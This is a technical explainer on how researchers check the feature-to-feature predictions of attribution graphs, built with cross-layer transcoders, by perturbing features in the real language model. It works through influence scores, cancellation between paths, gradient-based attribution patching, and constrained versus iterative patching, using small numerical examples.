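# Testing feature-influence claims by perturbation: how well attribution graphs predict observed activations

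## What an attribution graph claims and why it has to be tested

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a neural network, usually a language model, arrived at one particular output. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, internal units called features, and candidate next words. Its arrows represent the effect of one node on another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic presented the form of graph discussed here in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), which described graphs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

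One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG)". In the graph for this prompt, arrows run from features for the word "Digital" to features that promote a D in the right place, then to features that promote "DAG", and then to the output. If these arrows show causes, weakening the "Digital" features should weaken the later features too.

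Researchers compute an attribution graph in a simplified stand-in for the language model, one whose parts interact in ways that are easy to add up. The stand-in may work differently from the model, so researchers need to test the graph's claims by changing a feature inside the real model, recording what happens to the other features, and comparing the result with the graph's prediction.

### Activations, features and transcoders

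A transformer, the usual type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector at every token position. The running total is called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

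A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that position and the earlier ones. It then adds to the position's vector a weighted sum of linearly transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (each of these is a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix. The layer also has normalisation steps, which divide the vector by a measure of its size.

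A single neuron in a model often responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to understand the model neuron by neuron. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over several neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's activations in terms of features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and adds a fixed direction to the activations when it is active. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single recognisable concept. They usually name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so its label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

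The second network in this case is a transcoder, which takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a way of tracing circuits through MLPs with transcoders, and reported training them on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

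$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

and the transcoder's prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ determines what each feature responds to, and the decoder matrices $W_{dec}$ determine what it adds at each layer. JumpReLU returns its input, the feature's preactivation, unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, and returns zero otherwise.

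Training balances a penalty on the gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$ against a penalty on feature activity. Some reconstruction error always remains. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

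### From the underlying model to the local replacement model

The replacement model is the original network with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. The original network is called the underlying model. At each layer, the replacement model computes features from the current residual stream and uses their summed outputs in place of the MLP's output. Attention runs as usual. Errors accumulate across layers because an imperfect output at layer 3, for example, changes the input at layer 4, where the transcoder receives a vector unlike those in its training data.

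To match the underlying model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate version of the replacement model for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the underlying model on the prompt and store its internal values. In the replacement model, they then freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which normalisation divides) at the stored values. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

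This version matches the underlying model exactly on the chosen prompt. Both start from the same token vectors, and because attention patterns and denominators are fixed at their original values, the first attention step gives the same result in both. At the first MLP, the local replacement model outputs $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y})$, which equals $y$, so the residual stream entering the next layer is also identical. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the logits match too. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the construction to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], describes the match as exact up to floating-point rounding error.

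Freezing also helps make the interactions between features linear. A transformer is nonlinear in its MLP neurons, attention patterns and normalisation. Once transcoder features replace the neurons, and attention patterns and normalisation are held constant, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold on each feature. One feature's output then affects the next feature's preactivation only through multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. *DifFRACT* adds that this linearity assumes the set of active features stays the same. A change large enough to switch a feature on or off breaks that assumption.

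### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on its one prompt. It has four types of node:

- token embeddings, the vectors with which the prompt enters the model;
- active features, each at a particular token position;
- error nodes, which stand for the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reconstruct;
- output nodes, for the likeliest next tokens (enough to cover 95% of the probability, and at most ten).

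An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear effect of one unit of that activation on the target's preactivation. To find $w_{s \to t}$, one takes the vector that the source adds at each layer before the target, carries it forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention, measures how far it lies along the direction to which the target responds, and sums over the layers. A large edge can therefore come from a strongly active source, from a strong connection, or from both.

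Because all of this is linear, a feature's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

This sum includes error nodes. In the acronym example, the largest inputs in the published graph to a feature that promotes "DA" are a layer-1 feature for "digital" (+0.098), a layer-1 feature for "analyses" (+0.083) and the layer-12 error node at the token "N" (+0.071). A feature for short acronyms contributes negatively (−0.020). The third-largest contribution therefore comes from something the transcoder did not capture, and the graph cannot trace it further back because error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for computing these graphs, warn that a graph may fail to capture important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

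Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call the edge weights exact direct effects, conditional on the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The weights involve no estimation, unlike the gradient-based approximations of some earlier methods. But they are exact only for the local replacement model, and because the attention patterns are held fixed, a graph omits any influence one feature has on another by changing where the model attends.

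### Why an exact match is no evidence about mechanism

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the underlying model by construction, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. If a transcoder's features never activated, its prediction would be zero everywhere and the error terms would equal the entire MLP outputs. The local replacement model would still match the underlying model exactly, but its graph would contain no features.

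Ameisen and colleagues compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, a simpler function that matches a complicated one near a chosen point and diverges from it farther away. For example, $x^2$ and $2x - 1$ both equal 1 at $x = 1$, so evaluating them only there cannot distinguish them. At $x = 3$, they equal 9 and 5 respectively.

The local replacement model is, if anything, a weaker approximation of the original model than the line $2x - 1$ is of $x^2$. The line matches both the value and the slope of $x^2$ at the point of contact, whereas the error terms in the local replacement model are constants and correct only the values. How strongly the replacement model's MLP outputs respond to a small change depends on the transcoder, and nothing in the construction guarantees that this response matches the original model's.

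Comparing the local replacement model with the underlying model on other prompts does not help, because each prompt gets its own frozen values and error terms, which make the match exact again. The remaining option is to keep the prompt fixed and alter a feature in both models, moving their internal states away from the point where they agree. Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as the extent to which the two models respond alike to such perturbations.

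There is a reasonable argument that a transcoder and the model it is trained to match should respond alike. Chris Olah of Anthropic makes it in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), an informal note whose results he asks readers to treat as preliminary. He points out that many sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, so identical output does not imply an identical procedure. But two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. A transcoder is under a similar constraint, because training pushes it to match the model's activations layer by layer, which leaves limited room for a different mechanism.

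A transcoder still has some room to compute its answers differently from the network it imitates, as Olah shows. He trained one to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, and he made one list, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that detects that list and produces the whole answer by itself. The original network has no such feature. The transcoder learned this shortcut because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three.

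### Outputs, completeness and faithfulness

Published evaluations of these stand-ins measure several different things, and readers can mistake a good score on one for a good score on another.

Some evaluations test whether the stand-in reproduces the model's outputs. This test is only informative for the replacement model without error terms, since the local version matches by construction. With the largest CLT, the replacement model of the 18-layer network agreed with the underlying model on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as about half of prompts from the Pile, a public text collection. However, Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the underlying model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial ones. The figure would probably be higher on unfiltered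 text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7% agreement for a model of 0.6 billion parameters, but the model, transcoders and prompts all differ, so the increase can't be read as progress.

Other evaluations measure how complete the graph is, meaning how much of what it shows comes from features rather than error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this using influence, the summed strength of all paths between two nodes. Their replacement score counts only paths that lead all the way back to the prompt, while their completeness score includes partial credit for explained inputs along the way. On one example prompt, a CLT graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, and a PLT graph scored 0.37 and 0.78. Both scores are computed from the graph alone, without intervening in the underlying model.

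The terms are easy to confuse. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the replacement score as a measure of "reconstruction" and uses "replacement" for how well the whole stand-in model approximates the original, measured by top-token agreement and the difference between the two output distributions. The paper values replacement partly because perturbations should have the same effect in both models. This is the right goal, but agreement on unperturbed inputs does not measure whether the models meet it.

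A CLT can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the network computes them. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a two-layer network, with weights set by hand, that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer computes the XOR parts, and the second combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed the network perfectly, leaving no error for an error node to represent. Yet with enough sparsity pressure, it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs straight to the final answer. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network's computation, but the CLT's circuit contains no such connection.

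Readers of the post disagreed about how much unfaithfulness matters. One commenter cared about it only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, since repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school are different procedures even though they give the same product for every pair of numbers. Perturbation narrows this disagreement a good deal because it can change intermediate results as well as inputs. Changing a partial sum halfway through repeated addition changes the final product in a particular way, and a model of the school method would give no basis for predicting that change.

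## How a graph is turned into a prediction

The forecast that a perturbation test checks has to come from the graph's edges. When a single edge joins two features, working it out takes one line of arithmetic. An edge weight is proportional to the source's activation, so multiplying that activation by a factor $m$ multiplies the edge by $m$ as well. The target's preactivation then changes by

$$\Delta h_t = (m-1)\,A_{s \to t}.$$

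In the acronym graph, setting the "digital" feature to zero ($m = 0$) should lower the preactivation of the "DA" feature by 0.098, the weight of the edge between them. Reversing the sign of the "digital" feature ($m = -1$) should lower the preactivation by twice as much. Removing the feature for short acronyms, whose edge to "DA" is negative, should raise the preactivation by 0.020. The activation of the "DA" feature changes by the same amount as its preactivation, as long as the preactivation stays above the feature's threshold.

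Ameisen and colleagues point out that if researchers also freeze attention patterns in the underlying model, perturbation experiments are nearly certain to confirm direct effects, because the perturbation reaches the target through the same fixed weights used to compute the edge. Predictions about indirect effects are more informative. If feature A excites feature B, and B excites feature C, then suppressing A should weaken B and therefore C. Predicting this requires combining edges along the paths from A to C.

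### From edges to influence

The usual way to combine them is the influence score, which Ameisen and colleagues compute in four steps:

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix with a row for each target and a column for each source.
2. Replace every weight with its absolute value. (Setting negative weights to zero is an alternative.)
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Call the result $A$.
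4. Add up the powers of $A$:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

An entry of $A$ is the share of a target's input that comes directly from one source. An entry of $A^2$ multiplies the shares along each two-step path from a source to a target and adds the products. Higher powers do the same for longer paths. The series stops after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the network. The closed form holds because multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ leaves only $I$.

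The entry of $B$ for target $t$ and source $s$ is the influence of $s$ on $t$. A feature's influence on the model's output is the average of its influence on the output nodes, weighted by the probability of each node's token. Ameisen and colleagues also use this score to prune graphs, keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. *DifFRACT* uses the same matrix while building a graph, to choose which feature to trace back next.

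A small example shows how influence can be used to make a prediction. Suppose feature S has an activation of 3 and adds 3 to feature M. A token in the prompt adds 1 to M, so M has an activation of 4. M adds 4 to feature T, and S adds 1 to T directly, so T has an activation of 5. Assume for now that the thresholds are too low to matter.

M gets 0.75 of its input from S, and T gets 0.8 of its input from M and 0.2 from S. The influence of S on T is the direct share plus the share that passes through M:

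$$0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.8.$$

Ablating S lowers M from 4 to 1, so M's contribution to T also falls from 4 to 1. S's direct contribution of 1 also disappears, which reduces T from 5 to 1, a loss of 80%.

When a feature loses some fraction of its activation, its outgoing edges shrink by that fraction. The fraction T loses is therefore the sum, over its inputs, of each input's share times the fraction that input has lost. The two figures agree because applying this rule backwards from T to S is the same calculation as adding up the paths. The calculation works as long as every edge involved is positive and every feature stays above its threshold.

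### Cancellation between paths

Change one number in the example: let the direct edge from S to T be −3 instead of +1. T now receives 4 from M and −3 from S, so its activation is 1. In absolute terms its inputs are 4 and 3, which gives shares of 4/7 and 3/7. The influence of S on T is

$$\tfrac{3}{7} + 0.75 \times \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.86,$$

slightly more than before. Yet ablating S leaves T exactly where it was. M's contribution drops by 3, the direct contribution of −3 disappears, and the two changes cancel. Taking absolute values has turned a subtraction into an addition. Setting negative weights to zero does not help much, because the influence of S is then 0.75.

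In this example, ranking the features by influence even gives the wrong order. M's influence on T is 4/7 (about 0.57), which is less than S's. But ablating M lowers T's preactivation from 1 to −3 and switches T off, whereas ablating S does nothing. The change of 4 is also four times T's original activation, while an influence score can't exceed 1.

Influence therefore predicts only how effects tend to rank, not their direction or, when signs are mixed, their size. Across many pairs of features, those with more influence should tend to show larger effects, though cancellation will produce some exceptions. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues divide the observed change in the target by the target's original activation, take the absolute value because influence has no sign, and compare the resulting ranking with the ranking by influence.

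Cancellation can also make influence too low if it happens before absolute values are taken. *DifFRACT* works with images that have 1,024 positions, and to keep its graphs readable it sums a feature's edges over all positions before computing the influence scores used for pruning. A feature that contributes +2 to the target from one position and −2 from another therefore gets an edge of zero and has no influence through that edge. *DifFRACT* acknowledges that summing can hide structure this way, but did not find it to be the main limitation for the targets it studied.

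One reason to discard the signs is that positive and negative inputs can nearly cancel, which makes their shares of the net input very large. If a node receives +10 and −9.9, its net input is 0.1, and dividing by that gives shares of 100 and −99, which then multiply along every path through the node. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested removing normalisation and allowing negative values in a different kind of graph, which traces influence through the sentences a model generates. Without normalisation, values exploded along the paths. When negative values were allowed as well, they also erased some contributions. All the variants still gave better attributions than methods that did not use the graph.

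*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that contributions should keep their signs and that replacing them with magnitudes is a mistake, because in a locally linear system signed contributions along different paths add, even when the paths share edges. According to the paper, the difficulty comes from the intervention. After an ablation, the remaining components compute something different, so the original contributions no longer apply.

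Whether a signed or unsigned score is better depends on what the score is for. In the cancelling example, S contributes to T's value by two routes, and someone reading the graph would want to see both. An unsigned score keeps S in the graph for that reader. Someone who wants to know what removing S does to T needs the signed sum, which is zero.

### Other predictors

The signed sum can be computed without normalisation. It equals the derivative of T's preactivation with respect to S's activation in the local replacement model, including the path through M, multiplied by S's activation. In the original example, one unit of S adds 1 to M, which adds 1 to T, and also adds 1/3 to T directly, so the derivative is 4/3. Multiplying by S's activation of 3 gives 4, the amount that T loses. In the cancelling example, the derivative is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the predicted change is 0, which is also correct.

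Influence can also be compared with simpler predictors, such as the weight of the direct edge alone or the activation of the source. The source's activation doesn't depend on its connections, so it gives the same prediction for every target. The table applies each predictor to S and T.

| | Direct edge +1 | Direct edge −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of ablating S on T | falls by 4 (5 to 1) | none (stays at 1) |
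| Influence of S on T | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Direct edge weight | +1 | −3 |
| Activation of S | 3 | 3 |
| Signed gradient times activation | 4 | 0 |

Using the direct edge alone, one would predict a fall of 1 in the original example and a rise of 3 in the cancelling one. The direct edge leaves out the route through M, so both predictions are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues used direct edges and activations as baselines for estimating a feature's effect on the model's output, and influence tracked the effects of ablation better than either.

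The signed gradient's predictions are exact in the table only because no feature crosses its threshold. If M's threshold were 2, ablating S would leave M with a preactivation of 1, so M would switch off and contribute nothing to T. T's preactivation would then be 0 in both examples, instead of the 1 predicted from the gradient. The derivative doesn't reflect this change because it is computed at the starting point, where M is well above its threshold. Similarly, a standard attribution graph has no nodes for inactive features, so it gives no predictions for features that a perturbation might switch on.

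Even so, the signs of edges are useful. In one of its graphs, *DifFRACT* found a feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges to features for cats. An influence score would mark this feature as important without showing that it inhibits the cat features. Reversing the feature on prompts for a dog produced no cats in 36 images, as expected, because other features still represented the dog. Suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 of 36 images. The combined test suppressed the dog features less strongly, so the comparison does not isolate one change, but the result is consistent with the negative edges.

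Other scores suit narrower questions. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares graphs of a model before and after an edit to its factual knowledge to find the nodes that the edit changed. Its candidate scores include how far a node's change in influence departs from the median change, and how much the distribution of its edge weights has shifted. It compares the resulting rankings by patching the nodes that each one selects. The baselines are a ranking by influence alone, a ranking by activation alone, and a random selection of nodes. Any such test benefits from a random baseline, because a ranking is useful only if perturbing its top features has more effect than perturbing randomly chosen active features.

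### Attribution patching and the limits of gradients

Researchers used gradients to predict the effects of interventions before attribution graphs existed. The approach grew out of activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and measure the change in an output score $M$. Each component needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

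Neel Nanda's attribution patching replaced these runs with an estimate. If $a$ is a component's activation and $a'$ is the value to be patched in, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components at once. For an ablation, $a'$ is zero, so the formula becomes minus the activation times the gradient. This is the signed predictor from the table, except that the gradient comes from the underlying model, including all its nonlinearities.

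Those nonlinearities make the prediction inaccurate when the gradient is small at the starting point but large further on, as is common in attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the underlying attention score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For example, a weight of 0.01 reaches roughly 0.5 when the score rises by about 4.6, but extrapolating from the initial gradient gives less than 0.06. Kramár and colleagues dealt with this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

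They also found that cancellation can hide important components. If a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total orders of magnitude too small. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values. In the cancelling example above, blocking M's layer would reveal the direct effect of size 3. Like influence, GradDrop discards the sign to avoid overlooking a component.

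In the same year, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, examined the version of attribution patching that scores connections between components. GPT-2 small, the model they studied, has 32,491 such edges. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points on the way between the two inputs:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}.$$

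Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the source component's outputs on the original and altered prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the two prompts' token embeddings, and $z_v$ is the target component's input. $L$ is a loss that rises as the model does worse on the task. Five steps were enough in practice. If the gradient is zero at the original prompt but not at points between the two prompts, the average still includes the effect.

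The difference was largest on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Hanna and colleagues used each method's scores to select a circuit, a subset of edges meant to reproduce the behaviour by itself. Circuits selected with the plain gradient were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. The plain gradient had missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for this task.

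Hanna and colleagues found that integrated-gradient scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the results of real patching on every task, always higher than that of the plain gradient. Over the full list of edges, however, the plain gradient's ranking was closer to the true one. Integrated gradients ranked edges more accurately only among roughly the top 50. Those are the edges that matter for choosing a circuit, since most others have little effect. But how accurate a predictor appears depends on the measure of agreement and on how many unimportant edges are included.

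Curvature no longer causes errors in the gradients used for attribution graphs, because the local replacement model is linear between thresholds. Researchers still use gradient estimates on real models, and later work has studied in more detail when those estimates fail.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching for a change $\delta = a' - a$ as

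$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. They found that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature at the patched component itself had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (0.04), and corrections based on it made the estimates worse. Computing the quadratic term for the whole network costs one extra backward pass. For large changes, they split the patch into steps and correct each one.

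On a GPT-2 task of working out which of two people receives an object, the plain gradient's error on the five most important components was 18% of the range of true effects. The single correction reduced this to 12%, and five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. One attention head that ranked 7th by its true effect ranked 27th by the plain gradient and 12th after the single correction. The correction can increase the error when the change is too large for a quadratic approximation. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps brought it down to 18%. On a factual recall task in Gemma-2-2B, the error was still about 41% after five steps.

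An option that takes less compute is to use the gradient halfway between the two activations. For example, $x^2$ increases by 8 when $x$ goes from 1 to 3. The slope at the start gives an estimate of $2 \times 2 = 4$, and the slope at the midpoint gives $4 \times 2 = 8$. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that midpoint gradients also come close to the true effect of patching in its experiments.

The reliability of the plain gradient varies greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots. The two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.97 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.10 in π0.5, which is not distinguishable from chance. The gradient estimates alone would not have revealed this difference.

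## How a feature is perturbed in the real model

The underlying model contains neurons and attention heads but no features, so researchers cannot turn a feature down in it directly. What they can change is the feature's contribution to the MLP outputs. The procedure of Ameisen and colleagues has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the activation $a$ of each feature.
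2. Choose a feature and a new activation $a'$ for it.
3. At each layer in a chosen range, swap the feature's old contribution to the MLP output for a new one: $$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a' - a)\,d^{\ell}.$$ Here $y^{\ell}$ is the stored MLP output and $d^{\ell}$ is the vector that one unit of the feature adds at layer $\ell$.
4. Run the model forward with the changed MLP outputs.
5. Apply the transcoder's encoder to the new residual stream to get the new activations of the other features, and compare them with the stored ones.

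The formula alters one feature's share of the MLP output and leaves the rest alone, including the part that the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

### Choosing the new activation

Setting $a'$ to zero is called ablation. If the feature had an activation of 3, ablation subtracts $3d^{\ell}$ at each layer in the range. In negative steering, researchers set the activation to a negative multiple of its original value. A factor of −1 changes the activation from 3 to −3, which subtracts $6d^{\ell}$ at each layer. To strengthen a feature, they multiply its activation by a number above 1. Multiplication can't change an inactive feature's activation of zero, so they have to pick a value for it.

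Ablation is the easiest of these to interpret, because zero is a value the feature often takes. A JumpReLU feature can never have a negative activation, so negative steering puts the model in a state that the transcoder cannot represent. Ameisen and colleagues use it anyway, because ablation is often too weak to change the model's output meaningfully. When they switch on an inactive feature, they often give it an activation well above its usual range. They suspect that even when a feature plays the role shown in the graph, perturbing it captures only part of the mechanism.

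Stronger steering is more likely to switch other features on or off, and when that happens the graph's linear predictions fail.

### Why cross-layer features are awkward

A per-layer feature writes to one layer, so researchers can perturb it fully there. Each edge of a cross-layer feature sums the feature's contributions at several layers, so changing the contribution at only one layer would test only part of the edge.

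Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding $(a'-a)\,d^{\ell}$ at every layer while the model runs can count the feature's effect twice. A cross-layer feature is trained to reproduce later MLP outputs whatever their cause, and in the real model, the MLP output at layer 2 may itself be a response to the output at layer 1. If so, removing the feature's vector at layer 1 also removes that response from the layer-2 output, and subtracting the layer-2 vector removes it a second time. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

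A model with three layers and one token position shows the problem. The example leaves out attention, normalisation and reconstruction error. Feature A is in layer 1, B in layer 2 and C in layer 3. Each feature reads the residual stream just before its own layer's MLP writes to it.

- A's layer-1 vector adds 2 to B, and the token adds another 2, so B has an activation of 4.
- The layer-2 MLP output adds 5 to C. The transcoder attributes 4 of this to B and 1 to A's layer-2 vector. C has an activation of 5.

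Ablating A is predicted to halve B, from 4 to 2. B's contribution to C would therefore also fall from 4 to 2, and A's own contribution of 1 would disappear, leaving C at 2.

Now suppose we subtract A's vectors at layers 1 and 2 while the real model runs, and the layer-2 MLP responds to the loss of A's layer-1 vector by halving the part of its output attributed to B, as predicted. If the MLP was producing the part attributed to A in response to A's layer-1 vector, that part disappears by itself, and the MLP adds 2 to C. Subtracting A's layer-2 vector then takes C down to 1, which is too low. If the MLP was instead computing that part from the token, it remains, and the subtraction correctly takes C from 3 to 2. Whether the subtraction double counts A's effect therefore depends on how the real model works, which the experiment is meant to determine.

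### Constrained patching

To avoid double counting, Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a procedure they call constrained patching. They first calculate the changed MLP outputs for the whole range of layers from the stored values of the unperturbed run, then hold the outputs at these values during the perturbed run. The MLPs in the range cannot respond to the perturbation, so nothing is removed twice. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs compute their outputs as usual.

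If the range covers layers 1 and 2 in the example, the layer-2 output is fixed at its stored value minus A's contribution, so it adds $5 - 1 = 4$ to C. B's measured activation falls to 2 because B reads the residual stream after A's layer-1 vector has been removed. But this fall doesn't affect C, because the fixed layer-2 output still includes B's contribution at full strength. The experiment measures A's direct effect on C but not its effect through B.

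If the range covers only layer 1, the output of the real layer-2 MLP can change in response, and C ends up at 2 or 3 depending on where A's layer-2 contribution came from. This version does test the link from B to C, but A's layer-2 vector stays in place unless the model's own computation removes it, so a value of 3 would not show that the graph was wrong about B.

A longer range changes more of what the feature writes but also blocks more of the model's response. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect.

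They also use the trade-off to predict how the choice of end layer changes the effect of steering. In the acronym graph from earlier, features for "Analytics" mostly promote "DAG" through intermediate features in layer 13 and beyond. If researchers steer the "Analytics" features negatively from layer 1 up to some end layer, the effect on the output should level off before the end layer reaches 13 and shrink as it approaches the top of the model. The method causes this shrinkage, because steering over a range that includes the intermediate features also stops them from passing on the change.

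### Iterative patching

Iterative patching instead allows the other features in the range to respond. At each layer, researchers recompute the features from the perturbed residual stream, keep the chosen feature at its new value, and decode the result to get the next MLP output. At the end of the range, they put the resulting residual stream back into the underlying model, which runs normally from there.

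If the range covers layers 1 and 2, B is recomputed as 2 and adds 2 to C, while A adds nothing, so C falls to 2. The table compares this result with those of the other methods. It has one column for C for each possible origin of A's layer-2 contribution.

| Method of ablating A | B | C, if that contribution depends on layer 1 | C, if it comes from the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the graph | 2 | 2 | 2 |
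| Subtracting A's vectors during the run | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Constrained patching, layer 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Constrained patching, layers 1–2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Iterative patching, layers 1–2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Iterative patching matches the prediction in both columns, but this is weak evidence for the graph because the layer-2 output and the graph both came from the same transcoder. The real layer-2 MLP played no part in the result, so it could have worked completely differently without affecting the match. Only the layers after the range can provide evidence about the underlying model.

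Iterative patching is useful for finding every effect a perturbation would have according to the replacement model, including activating features that were inactive on the original prompt. But errors build up from layer to layer as activations are repeatedly encoded and decoded. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it makes a more precise change and limits indirect effects within the range of patched layers.

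### Frozen attention

In these experiments, Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns at their values from the unperturbed run. The attention layers still carry a change from one token position to later ones, but the perturbation cannot alter where they attend. This keeps the comparison fair because the graph leaves out any effect that works by shifting attention.

Freezing attention also means that a graph can pass the test while missing the main part of the computation. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". A well-known mechanism, the induction head, does this by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from features for "Sally" to the output, but does not explain why the model attended to "Sally". With attention frozen, weakening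 the "Sally" features can confirm those edges, but weakening the features for the earlier "Aunt" can't show whether they direct attention, because the attention pattern can't change.

In the graph for the acronym prompt, the word "National" has very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it acts mainly by affecting attention patterns. An experiment with frozen attention cannot test this suggestion either.

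A multiple-choice question shows more directly what a test can miss when attention is frozen. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark an option as correct, and activating them on option C made the model answer "C". With attention frozen, activating them did not change the answer. These features would therefore look unimportant in a standard perturbation test, which freezes attention, even though they can determine the answer when attention is free to change.

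### Effects that are nearly guaranteed

Some of the effects that such a test measures are less informative than others. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly certain to match the prediction, so measuring it provides little information.

Researchers calculate the target feature's "observed" activation with the same encoder direction they used to compute the edge. Agreement between this activation and the edge's prediction therefore checks the arithmetic, but gives little evidence about whether the model's MLPs use the target feature the way the graph implies.

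Ameisen and colleagues add that the agreement is guaranteed when the range ends at the target's own encoder layer. All the MLP outputs that the target reads are then fixed in advance, so the perturbation can reach it only along the direct edge. The guarantee applies to the preactivation, and it is exact only if normalisation denominators also stay the same. In the three-layer example, C reads the residual stream before the layer-3 MLP writes to it, so C falls by exactly 1, the size of its direct edge from A, whether the range ends at layer 2 or layer 3.

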